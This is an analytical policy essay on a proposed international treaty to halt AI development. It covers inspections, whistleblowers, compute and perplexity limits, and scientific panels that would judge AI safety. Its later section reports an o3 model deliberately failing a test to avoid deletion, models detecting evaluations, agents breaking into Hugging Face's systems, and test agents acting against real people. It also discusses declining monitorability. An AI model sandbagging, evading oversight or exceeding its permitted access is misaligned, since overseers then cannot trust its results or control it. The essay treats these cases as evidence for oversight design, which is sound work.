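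The MIRI draft caps council-approved inspections at 20 a year. It would work better to entitle the United States and China to inspect up to 20 sites a year each in the other's territory without a vote. If they used some of these visits on places they didn't suspect, a request would no longer amount to an accusation. Requests from other members could go ahead unless the council voted to block them. Both governments would resist opening every base, and the INF Treaty let inspectors visit only listed sites. But both have already agreed to challenge inspections of "any facility or location" under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

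### Whether an unused power deters

An inspection power could work without being used if the risk of being caught deters governments from cheating. The negotiators of the test-ban treaty relied on this. According to an analysis in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, the breadth of the treaty's monitoring is meant to be "a significant deterrent" to evasion. Successful deterrence leaves no trace, though. Many states never built secret chemical weapons, but this is weak evidence that inspections deterred them, because most may never have wanted any.

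Syria is a clearer test, and the threat of inspection failed there. Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Convention in 2013 but hid part of its arsenal until Assad fell from power in December 2024, even though any member could have demanded an inspection at any time. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that OPCW inspectors found a significant cache of undeclared weapons after the new government promised to cooperate. The cache included rockets similar to those used in the 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta.

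A government planning to cheat has to consider the chance that others will find its hidden site, request an inspection, and expose the violation. Suppose intelligence services find half of all hidden sites and inspectors expose 80 percent of those they enter. If other governments request an inspection only one time in ten, the cheat's risk of exposure this way is 4 percent. If they always request one, it is 40 percent. After decades without a single request, governments learn to expect the lower figure.

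An inspection procedure also becomes less reliable when it goes unused. The OPCW trains for challenge inspections every year, and in May 2025 it held an exercise with live chemical agents in Slovakia. Yet that month, 51 of its 193 members had still not named an airport or other entry point for inspectors, and 107 had given no details of the radio frequencies inspectors could use. Regular visits under a quota would reveal such gaps before an emergency.

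### Whistleblowers and asylum

People who work at a hidden site can reveal it without any vote. Under Article X of the MIRI draft, employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers can report violations, openly or anonymously, to the CTB or to any member government. Governments may not punish them or their families, and secrecy clauses in their contracts don't apply to such reports. Members must also offer them asylum, give them travel documents and help them leave safely. Scher and colleagues included these rules because the Non-Proliferation Treaty and IAEA safeguards don't protect informants from their own governments.

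There are precedents for taking in people who report hidden AI projects. A 1949 American law lets the Central Intelligence Agency bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Scher and colleagues say refugee law may need an amendment, because asylum depends on a well-founded fear of persecution and reporting an AI project is not yet a recognized ground. They also mention cash rewards, but warn that governments may see these as paying their citizens to defect.

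A hidden project is more likely to be exposed if more people know about it. If each person had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 200 staff would have an 87 percent chance of exposure that year, while one with 20 staff would have an 18 percent chance. AI researchers may be more willing to talk than weapons scientists, because some of them believe that a secret superintelligence project could kill their families. But as AI takes over more of the programming and research, a hidden project will need fewer staff, so fewer people could report it.

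Fear can also keep a whole group silent. The OPCW (2026) reported that experts from Assad's weapons program told it about undeclared items in August 2025, eight months after he fell, and that inspectors visited the location early the next year. The experts could have spoken in the previous decade, but the government they would have exposed was still in power. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, described Israel's nuclear weapons program to a British newspaper in 1986. He was already abroad, but Israeli agents lured him to Rome and kidnapped him, and he spent 18 years in prison. Asylum for whistleblowers would have to begin before publication and include physical protection.

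The MIRI draft makes mistreating a whistleblower a violation, but the Executive Council decides whether a violation has occurred. If that finding requires consensus, as the council's other decisions do, China or the United States could block a finding that it had jailed its own whistleblower. Asylum in another member state doesn't depend on the council, so it is the most reliable of these protections for whistleblowers who can leave their country.

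A leak can also fall short of proof. RUSI's *Trove of documents reveals alleged chemical weapons stockpile in Sudan* (2026) quotes an assessment that the leaked images strongly suggest a weapons program but can't confirm the stockpile on their own. A technician's photographs of server racks would have the same weakness, because the racks could hold ordinary computers or the photographs could be fake. Whistleblowers are most useful for telling inspectors which building to enter, so protecting them is much more useful if the treaty gives inspectors the right to enter.

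## Who may change the compute limits as training becomes more efficient

Inspectors apply the treaty's compute limits when they enter a suspected site or review a company's training plan. In the MIRI draft, the main limits are 16 H100-equivalents for an unmonitored set of chips, 10²² FLOP for a training run without approval, and 10²⁴ FLOP for any training run. As training methods improve, a fixed limit allows more capable AI.

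### How fast a fixed limit loosens

Scher and colleagues assume that training becomes three times as efficient each year. At that rate, matching what 10²⁴ FLOP could do when the treaty took effect would require 10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ FLOP after t years, or about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP after two years and 10²² after about 4.2 years. A developer with 16 H100s could do a 10²² FLOP run in about a week without asking anyone for permission.

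The threefold figure is rounded from a 2024 estimate. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), that estimate was based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, and the computation needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. The 95 percent confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which means a yearly efficiency gain of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

Newer estimates tend to be higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of about sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched an earlier model's capabilities with less computation. The yearly reductions ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of around tenfold, but the paper calls the method "quite unreliable" because there were so few cases. *The Closing Window* (2026) puts the range of estimates at threefold to sixtyfold.

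| Yearly efficiency gain | FLOP needed after two years to match the original 10²⁴ | Time 16 H100s would need for that run | Time until 10²² FLOP is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8-fold | 3.1 × 10²³ | 7 months | 7.8 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²² | 20 days | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | 10²² | 7 days | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 5 hours | 1.1 years |

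Small clusters may become dangerous more slowly than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains were much larger in big training runs than in small ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, far below any proposed limit, methods may have improved only 20-fold in ten years, compared with the 22,000-fold implied by the 2024 estimate. But those gains came from an industry that could always buy more chips. A halt would give researchers a strong reason to get more out of small runs, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that they might develop algorithms that do so increasingly well under a long-term limit on computation.

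A fixed limit on unmonitored chips also becomes less strict as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year, and to about one after two and a half, to keep its original effect. Scher and colleagues mention eight as a possible lower limit, which would offset less than eight months of progress. They also expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. Below some size, lowering the legal limit therefore doesn't change what inspectors can detect.

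### What the research ban is for

Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research into more efficient training, to slow efficiency gains themselves. The whitelist supports this restriction, because a company that discovers a better method can't use it in a declared run above 10²² FLOP until the CTB adds it to the list. Nobody checks the code of runs below 10²² FLOP, so the company could use the method there immediately.

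The ban would have to work very well to make revisions unnecessary. The two training thresholds are a factor of 100 apart. If the ban cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, 10²² FLOP could train a model as capable as 10²⁴ FLOP could at the start after about 11 years instead of four. To delay that for 30 years, the ban would have to hold the gain to about 17 percent a year. Scher and colleagues point out that today's AIs need far more data than people do to learn the same things, which suggests that much better algorithms are possible. They also expect some progress despite the ban.

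In a halt that might last decades, the power to revise the compute limit matters more than where the limit starts, because a lower starting limit would only delay the point at which more efficient training makes it too loose. *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists proposed thresholds for regulating training that range from 10²¹ FLOP, in the treaty for a global compute cap, to 10²⁵ FLOP, from the campaign group PauseAI. The highest is 10,000 times the lowest, a difference that threefold yearly gains in training efficiency would cover in a little over eight years.

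### Amendments, adjustments and emergency changes

Governments usually change a treaty by amendment. They agree on new text, and then each government ratifies it at home, which can take years. A state that doesn't ratify often remains under the old text.

Treaties on fast-moving subjects tend to delegate some authority, so that a smaller body or an official can make binding decisions within bounds the members have agreed on. In a technical adjustment, a treaty organization changes a number or a list by a procedure that all members accepted when they joined, so they don't have to ratify the change. An emergency change takes effect immediately but needs approval afterwards to stay in force.

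The plans for a halt differ in how often the limits would change. Members of the compute-cap treaty would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* also cites a recommendation by the researchers Heim and Koessler to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. If training efficiency triples each year, a limit would become three times too loose between yearly meetings but only about 20 percent too loose in two months. Diplomats can't renegotiate a treaty six times a year, so they would have to delegate such frequent revisions. National and regional laws already do this. The European Union's AI Act, for example, lets EU officials revise its threshold. In *A Narrow Path*, the job would presumably fall to the International AI Safety Commission, which oversees the common rules.

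### The 30-day rule in the MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft, even an amendment needs only the consensus of the two-member Executive Council.

The draft is less clear about ordinary adjustments. Article III has the CTB "propose" changes to technical definitions, while Article IV lets it "modify" the training thresholds under the Article III process. If the CTB can only propose a new limit, both governments must approve it, but if the CTB can modify the limit itself, the change stands unless one of them objects. Only in the first case could a government reluctant to publicly approve a limit on its own companies block the change by staying silent.

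The emergency rule is clearer. If inaction would pose a security risk, the director-general can immediately change the training thresholds, the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, and any council member can veto it.

Requiring approval from both China and the United States makes the written limits very hard to raise, but it also lets either country undo a necessary tightening by withholding its approval. Suppose the director-general learns in March of a technique that makes training ten times as efficient and lowers every limit tenfold the same day. If either country declines to approve the change in April, the old limits return.

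The damage would be greatest from unmonitored runs just under 10²² FLOP. Anyone could use the new technique in such a run and get roughly what 10²³ FLOP would have produced in February, so a legal set of 16 H100s could do what took 160 then. Declared runs above 10²² FLOP would still need written consent from American and Chinese inspectors, and the technique would not be on the whitelist. Article III doesn't specify whether the director-general could issue the same emergency change again on day 31.

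Exemptions make the imbalance worse because, as written, a CTB exemption that allows training above the ban threshold stands unless a government objects, while an emergency cut ends unless both governments approve it. Reversing those defaults would make more sense for a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence. Such an exemption would then need active approval from both governments, and an emergency cut would stay in force unless both voted to end it.

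### Treaties that change their own rules

The members of the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, have repeatedly tightened its limits. The protocol originally required industrial countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the century. In 1990 the members adjusted this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

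The members must first try to reach consensus on an adjustment. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those voting can adopt it, provided that this majority includes more than half of the developing countries voting and more than half of the others. The adjustment binds every member, even those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after official notice. The members have reached consensus each time, probably in part because a government that held out could be outvoted.

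The adjustment procedure applies only to chemicals that the protocol already controls. Adding hydrofluorocarbons took an amendment, agreed in Kigali in 2016, which binds only the states that ratify it. By the same logic, lowering a FLOP limit would be an adjustment, but replacing FLOP with a different measure would require an amendment.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar division. A single negative vote can defeat an amendment, but technical changes to the annexes, including the lists of chemicals, follow a simpler procedure. The director-general evaluates a proposal and the Executive Council makes a recommendation. If the council recommends the change and no member objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a member objects, the full conference decides, by a two-thirds vote if necessary. An approved change normally binds every member after 180 days.

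Members used this procedure to add Novichok nerve agents after attackers poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed additions that October, and Russia later proposed its own. The full conference adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019. The new entries took effect in June 2020, almost 20 months after the first proposal. If training efficiency tripled every year, it would increase about sixfold in that time.

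The delay was tolerable because the Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not. Novichoks were already illegal as weapons, and listing them added declaration and inspection requirements. Article I of the MIRI draft contains a comparable general ban, which forbids members to permit "activities that materially advance toward ASI". This ban could cover a dangerous small training run before anyone lowered the limit, but Article IV allows runs below 10²² FLOP without oversight or approval. Negotiators would therefore need to make clear that Article I takes priority.

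The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, changes many of its safety rules by tacit acceptance, which treats silence as consent. Previously, changes to its main safety convention needed formal acceptance from two-thirds of the members, and none of those adopted between 1966 and 1973 got enough acceptances to take effect. Under the 1974 convention, two-thirds of the governments voting can adopt most technical changes. A change then takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the members object, or members with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. If it takes effect, it doesn't bind governments that objected in time.

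| Procedure | Consent needed | Can a member reject the change and stay in the treaty? | Normal minimum time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI emergency change | Director-general for 30 days, then every council member | Yes, if it has a veto on the council | None |
| Montreal adjustment | Consensus, or two-thirds with majorities in both groups of countries | No | About a year, including notice |
| Chemical Weapons Convention technical change | No objections, or a decision by the full conference | No | More than six months |
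| IMO tacit acceptance | Two-thirds to adopt, then too few objections to block | Yes, by objecting in time | About 18 months |

The IMO's opt-out wouldn't suit a halt, because a country that objected could go on training at the old limit. Its tonnage rule would also be awkward to copy, because if states with half of the world's AI chips could block a change, the United States could probably block one alone. The Montreal rule is better for a limit that must bind everyone, but a year's delay is too long after a sudden breakthrough. The shift to the transformer design accounts for 72 percent of the efficiency gains measured in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of computation. A committee that planned for steady yearly progress would have been unprepared for that shift.

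The MIRI draft's emergency power is faster than any of these procedures and worth keeping, but its cuts should last a year instead of 30 days unless the United States and China both vote to end them sooner. Both would still have to consent to make a cut permanent. They would dislike being bound for a year by an official's decision, even if they had chosen the official together. Whether they should accept this depends on how dangerous they think AI is. Keeping a limit too tight for a year would delay some useful models, but if Scher and colleagues are right, a limit that is too loose could allow an irreversible disaster.

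### Perplexity as a limit

Compute limits need constant revision because they measure what goes into training, and a limit on the resulting model might need revising less often. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews several alternatives, all with drawbacks. Training algorithms are hard to quantify, and there is no standard measure of the quality of training data. The number of parameters in a model rises with the compute used to train it but is harder to monitor.

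Tests of ability also go out of date, though they seem a more direct measure than compute. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93 percent without cheating, and a treaty limit set at 95 percent would never stop anyone. Developers also learn the score only after training the model, when the treaty may already have failed.

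In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) that developers should instead compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the piece of text that came next a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and lower is better for both.

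Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would promise not to go below an agreed level, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor their models better. He didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On the logarithmic scale OpenAI used for its published scores, GPT-3.5 scored roughly 0.99, and the company's latest models score below 0.8. A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Both proposals are for promises between companies, but a treaty could use the same measure.

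One major advantage of limiting perplexity instead of computation is that the limit stays equally strict as algorithms improve. If a better algorithm lets a company reach the same loss with a third of the computation, a FLOP limit becomes three times too loose. For this reason, a staff member at METR, which evaluates advanced models, called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

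Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, replied on 4 December. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) called loss "an excellent research tool" but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the details in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on a combined measure of capability, compared with 149 for o3, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

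Kaplan also objects that companies could respond by altering their training, at almost no cost, so that the loss looked worse without making the model weaker. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing AI that acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic found evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks had contributed to some recent incidents.

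A perplexity limit would also loosen over time. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their capability scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as those of the best such models overall. If the same holds for other models, capping perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, especially once a cap has pushed companies to seek gains elsewhere. As an extreme example of gaming the measure, Ivanov describes a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

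Some of these problems are smaller for a compute limit. The MIRI draft counts reinforcement learning as training, so developers couldn't avoid the FLOP thresholds by shifting effort to it. Inspectors can also estimate FLOP before a run starts and count the chips at a site whose operator won't cooperate, whereas measuring perplexity requires having the model. Even for declared models, perplexity scores depend on the test text and on how each model divides text into pieces, as Mowshowitz points out. The CTB would need its own secret test and a way to adjust for those differences.

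Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds how a company divides its computing power among uses. These measures would help a treaty body decide when a limit was out of date, but most describe a finished model or a whole company, so they can't replace a rule that inspectors apply before a training run begins.

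A treaty could keep FLOP as the legal limit and use perplexity to update it. The CTB would record the perplexity of an existing model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, then check every few months how much computation was needed to match it. If that amount fell to 5 × 10²³ FLOP, every compute limit would be halved unless both superpowers agreed to keep it unchanged. Companies would have a reason to hide efficient methods, so the CTB would need to run some of these tests itself. The tests would still miss secret methods and gains from reinforcement learning, so the director-general would need the emergency power for those.

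## Scientific panels that advise on whether AI is safe

A treaty body can lower a compute limit once it knows that training has become more efficient. Before raising the limits or ending the halt, governments would want to know whether more capable AI is safe, and they would presumably ask scientists. Scientific bodies can summarize evidence for governments, advise them on technical rules, or certify that someone has met a condition. Certification gives scientists the most power because a legal change can follow directly from their finding.

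### How older bodies do these jobs

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) summarizes evidence in reports by scientists whom governments nominate. A bureau that the governments elect chooses among the nominees. The IPCC answers to its 195 member governments, whose representatives approve the summary of each report line by line. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) credits this political involvement with getting the findings into national and international policy. The first report, in 1990, helped persuade governments to negotiate the climate convention they adopted in 1992. But a full cycle takes five to seven years, and critics accuse the IPCC of softening its predictions to reach compromise. If training efficiency tripled every year, it would rise 243-fold in five years, so a panel advising on a halt would need to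 work much faster.

The Montreal Protocol's assessment panels advise its members on rules. The members nominate the experts, appoint the panels' co-chairs and receive their reports. After the ban on chlorofluorocarbons, a country that still needed some for asthma inhalers had to apply for an exemption and show that the use was necessary for health or safety, or critical for society, and that no feasible alternative existed. One of the panels examined each application and recommended an amount, and the members decided.

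The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board also advises on rules, but it answers to the director-general, who appoints its members after consulting governments. The board warned that chemicals meant to knock people out can't be relied on not to kill, because their effect depends on the dose. More than 120 hostages had died in 2002 after Russian forces pumped such a chemical into a Moscow theater. In 2021 the OPCW's member states voted that the Convention's exception for law enforcement doesn't cover spraying these chemicals.

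Inspectors usually handle certification. In January 2016 the IAEA reported that Iran had completed the first steps of its nuclear deal, which included removing about two-thirds of its centrifuges. A 2015 Security Council resolution ended the UN's earlier sanctions resolutions on Iran once the Council received the report. Governments could accept this arrangement because inspectors can count centrifuges, but inspectors have no comparable way to measure whether an AI is safe.

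### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to summarize evidence. More than 2,600 people applied for its 40 seats, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended the members, no more than two from any country, and the Assembly appointed them. They serve in a personal capacity, disclose their interests and publish without UN approval. They write an annual report and can add shorter briefs on urgent subjects, but they don't set rules or prescribe policy.

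The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the panel and its associated forum a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United States is one of the two governments that would run the council in the MIRI draft, and it would hardly let a panel it objects to decide when a halt ends.

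Governments also disagreed about who should influence the panel. Developing countries wanted a modest role in guiding it, and richer countries opposed any such role, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Everyone wanted to protect the panel from technology companies, but four of its 40 members work mainly for large American ones. The founding resolution did not specify how the panel should write its reports or handle disagreements.

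The United Nations thus chose nearly the opposite of what Pouget and colleagues had recommended. They wanted a slow UN report that governments would help write, and a faster annual assessment of advanced AI by independent scientists under another organization. They warned that a UN process led only by scientists could dilute the material on AI risks and still fail to win governments' support.

There were early signs of dilution. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides for a UN audience in May 2026, Glenn (2026) quoted the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as saying that members were much more worried about current harms and inequality. Bengio expected the report to mention deception by AI but not the possibility that people could lose control of it. In its preliminary report in July, the panel went somewhat further, writing that reliable methods for keeping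 control of highly autonomous systems were lacking (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first brief to the incident. It announced the brief on 21 September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable.

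The UN panel can evidently work in months, while the IPCC takes years. But a panel advising on the end of a halt would have to warn of an incident before it happened. The UN panel's mandate also excludes military AI, so it couldn't assess the projects that governments would most want to hide from each other.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned a separate report on general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed to its second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations each nominated an adviser. The writers, chaired by Bengio, had full discretion over the content, so the advisers could comment on the text but not veto any of it. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute and Mila,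 a research institute in Quebec, ran the secretariat.

Pouget and colleagues praised the 2024 interim edition as the biggest step so far towards a global understanding of these risks, but also listed its limits. Most of the countries involved were rich. Ireland's adviser objected that the tone was "excessively negative". The report relied on published sources and could not use secret or proprietary data, which a decision to end a halt would probably depend on. Bengio also has a role in both the report and the UN panel, so if both concluded that AI was safe, governments would not have two fully independent opinions.

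### What would have to be true before the halt ended

Scher and colleagues suggest ending the halt once alignment research has a record of success over several years, experts agree that its methods work, controls on misuse are strong, and a globally monitored project is ready. They add that leaders may want answers to mass unemployment and the concentration of power. None of these conditions appears in the articles that define the council's powers.

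The MIRI draft leaves the decision to end the halt to the Executive Council and creates no scientific body. The United States and China could together end the halt even if every alignment researcher objected, or continue it after every researcher was satisfied. Requiring both countries to agree protects each from the other, but it offers much less protection if companies and generals press both to resume development.

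A track record would also be hard to build. During the halt, researchers could study only existing models and the modest new ones that the compute limits allow. But Scher and colleagues themselves expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in AI so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a failure. If they are right, ten years of success with weak models wouldn't show whether much more capable AI would be safe.

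Some safety researchers would prefer slow, closely supervised development to a full halt, and complain that the plan offers no way to end the halt. They think more capable models would be useful as research assistants and experimental subjects, so banning them would slow the research that is supposed to end the ban. They also doubt that a halt could last for decades. They would rather build the most capable AI that people can confidently control and use it for this research while the agreement holds.

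Defenders of the halt reply that the council could approve more development as soon as researchers produced a credible safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe for a particular use. Governments could also grant a research team extra computing power if independent experts confirmed the need. Writing detailed exit criteria today would mean guessing at science that doesn't exist yet. Scher and colleagues also distrust the plan to have AI do the research, arguing that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly and stronger ones too dangerous to use.

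The reply shows that an exit is possible but leaves open who would judge a safety case and by what standard. A treaty can settle both in advance. Requests for extra computing power could follow the Montreal model. A team that wanted to exceed the limits would have to show a scientific panel that its experiment was relevant to safety and that a smaller one would not be enough. The draft already allows exemptions for safety evaluations, so it would only need to add the panel and this test.

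How long to wait also depends on how well the inspections work. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement. Suppose that resuming today carried a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, that ten more years of research would cut it to 1 percent, and that a successful secret project would end in catastrophe half the time. If the chance of a successful secret project were 0.5 percent a year, waiting ten years would carry a total risk of about 3.4 percent, so waiting would be safer. If it were 1 percent a year, the total would be about 5.7 percent, and resuming would be safer. These numbers are made up, but a panel asked only about alignment would leave out the risk of a secret project.

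### Whether a panel could tell

A panel would begin with less information than the companies it was judging. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results companies choose to share. Companies also built 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025, so they have much of the expertise. The panel might need industry scientists to understand the newest methods, but if it were full of them, its members' former employers would stand to gain billions if it judged AI safe.

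Under a treaty, the CTB could require companies to hand over models and test records, and the panel could exclude anyone with a current financial interest. But better access wouldn't make the tests themselves reliable.

A model may behave differently when it is being tested than when it is not. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test. According to a hidden note, they would delete models with high scores. The model worked out the correct answers but submitted a failing score. In UK government tests, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, recognized that it was being tested 80 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for its predecessor.

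To be 95 percent confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one task in 50,000, a panel would need about 150,000 tests in a row without a failure. If the model recognized 80 percent of the tests as tests and always behaved well in those, the panel would need about 750,000. If it recognized all of them, no number would be enough. The tests also wouldn't cover situations that testers can't stage, such as a real opportunity to seize power.

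Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, but this requires much deeper access than companies normally give outsiders. Or they can read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but this method is becoming less dependable. The British government's AI Security Institute states in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that "alignment is not solved" and that developers can't guarantee how their systems will behave. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

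Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to detect. In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its own hacking tests had gone outside their assigned task and acted against real people. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, and by October it had tightened its controls on internet access and resumed most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A panel could test a possible superintelligence only after allowing someone to build it.

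Experts would still disagree after seeing the same evidence, and how a panel combined their views could decide the outcome. On a panel of 40, for example, 30 members might put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent and ten might put it at 20 percent. A rule based on the median estimate, 0.1 percent, would allow development to resume, while one based on the average, about 5 percent, would almost certainly forbid it. The MIRI draft calls for a consensus, which would also forbid it unless whoever appointed the panel had left out those ten members. The treaty should therefore specify the method for combining estimates before anyone knows what they are, and the panel should publish the full range.

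A panel could therefore establish that an AI is unsafe much more easily than that it is safe, because one serious failure is enough to show danger, while even a long series of passed tests leaves room for doubt. A panel that examined the Hugging Face incident during a halt could confidently have advised against resuming, but it is much less clear what evidence would let it advise in favor.

### Who should have to prove the case

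When the evidence is this one-sided, the burden of proof may determine whether a halt ever ends, and it would also determine how strict a conditional pause was.

Developers asked to prove that a model has no hidden goals would be in a similar position to Iraq in the 1990s, which had to prove that it had no banned weapons. The Security Council banned Iraqi oil exports in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and decided in April 1991 to keep the ban until it agreed that Iraq had disarmed. Iraq secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 but kept poor records, so it couldn't prove this later. The United States could veto an end to the embargo, which lasted, with exceptions for humanitarian purchases, until after the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

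Whaling is a closer parallel because its scientists found an answer. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling and promised to review the ban by 1990 using the best scientific advice. Its Scientific Committee devised a method for setting safe catches and recommended it unanimously. The commission declined to adopt it in 1993, and the committee's chairman resigned in protest. The commission accepted the method a year later but never used it to allow a commercial catch. Ending the ban required three-quarters of the votes, and many members had come to oppose whaling whether or not it was sustainable. Norway, which had formally objected to the ban, resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019.

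A halt on AI could also continue after its stated conditions have been met if some governments came to value it for protecting jobs or slowing a rival. That would encourage other countries to abandon it, as Norway and Japan did when they resumed commercial whaling. Whales survived those decisions, but if Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, humanity might not survive a similar decision by a country with enough AI chips.

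The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a first term of 25 years, after which those who wanted its restrictions to continue needed a majority of members to extend it. In 1995 the members made it permanent. A fixed term reassures countries that they aren't signing away a technology forever. But well over a hundred members wanted to keep the nuclear treaty. In a two-member council that works by consensus, either superpower could end the halt by declining to renew it.

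| Rule for ending the halt | Who has to make the case | If the United States and China disagree | If both want to resume but scientists doubt it is safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both governments must agree to resume (MIRI draft) | Those who would resume | The halt continues | Development resumes |
| The halt expires unless both governments renew it | Those who would continue the halt | Development resumes | Development resumes |
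| A panel's finding ends the halt automatically, as the IAEA's report ended the Iran sanctions | Those who would resume | The panel decides | The halt continues |
| A panel must find it safe, and both governments must then agree | Those who would resume | The halt continues | The halt continues |

The last rule best suits a danger that may be irreversible. A mistaken delay would do serious harm by holding back medical and economic benefits for years, but people could still correct it. Two superpowers determined to resume could change the treaty or leave it, but they would have to do so openly, against a published scientific finding. For that finding to be taken seriously, countries outside the council should choose a substantial share of the panel.

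To keep the halt from continuing after the reasons for it are gone, the treaty could require the panel to report every two years on each condition for resuming. It could also require any government that refused to resume after a favorable finding to explain which condition it thought was unmet. Governments can give insincere reasons, but other members could at least check them against the evidence.

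The panel could also judge smaller steps than certifying that superintelligence is safe. It might advise on raising the training limit from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for one supervised project, and then on whether the resulting model behaved as its builders had predicted. Successful predictions would be better evidence than passed tests alone, because builders would have to show that they understood the model. Advocates of supervised development and advocates of a halt could both accept much of this, but they would still disagree about how many steps to take, since nobody knows at which step a failure would become irreversible.

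## Staffing and funding the verification secretariat

A scientific panel can compare a model's behavior with its builders' predictions only if someone has checked how the builders trained it. In the MIRI draft, the CTB would do much of that checking. Article III lists the CTB's divisions but gives no staffing numbers, and it covers funding in one sentence.

### The skills and the price of them

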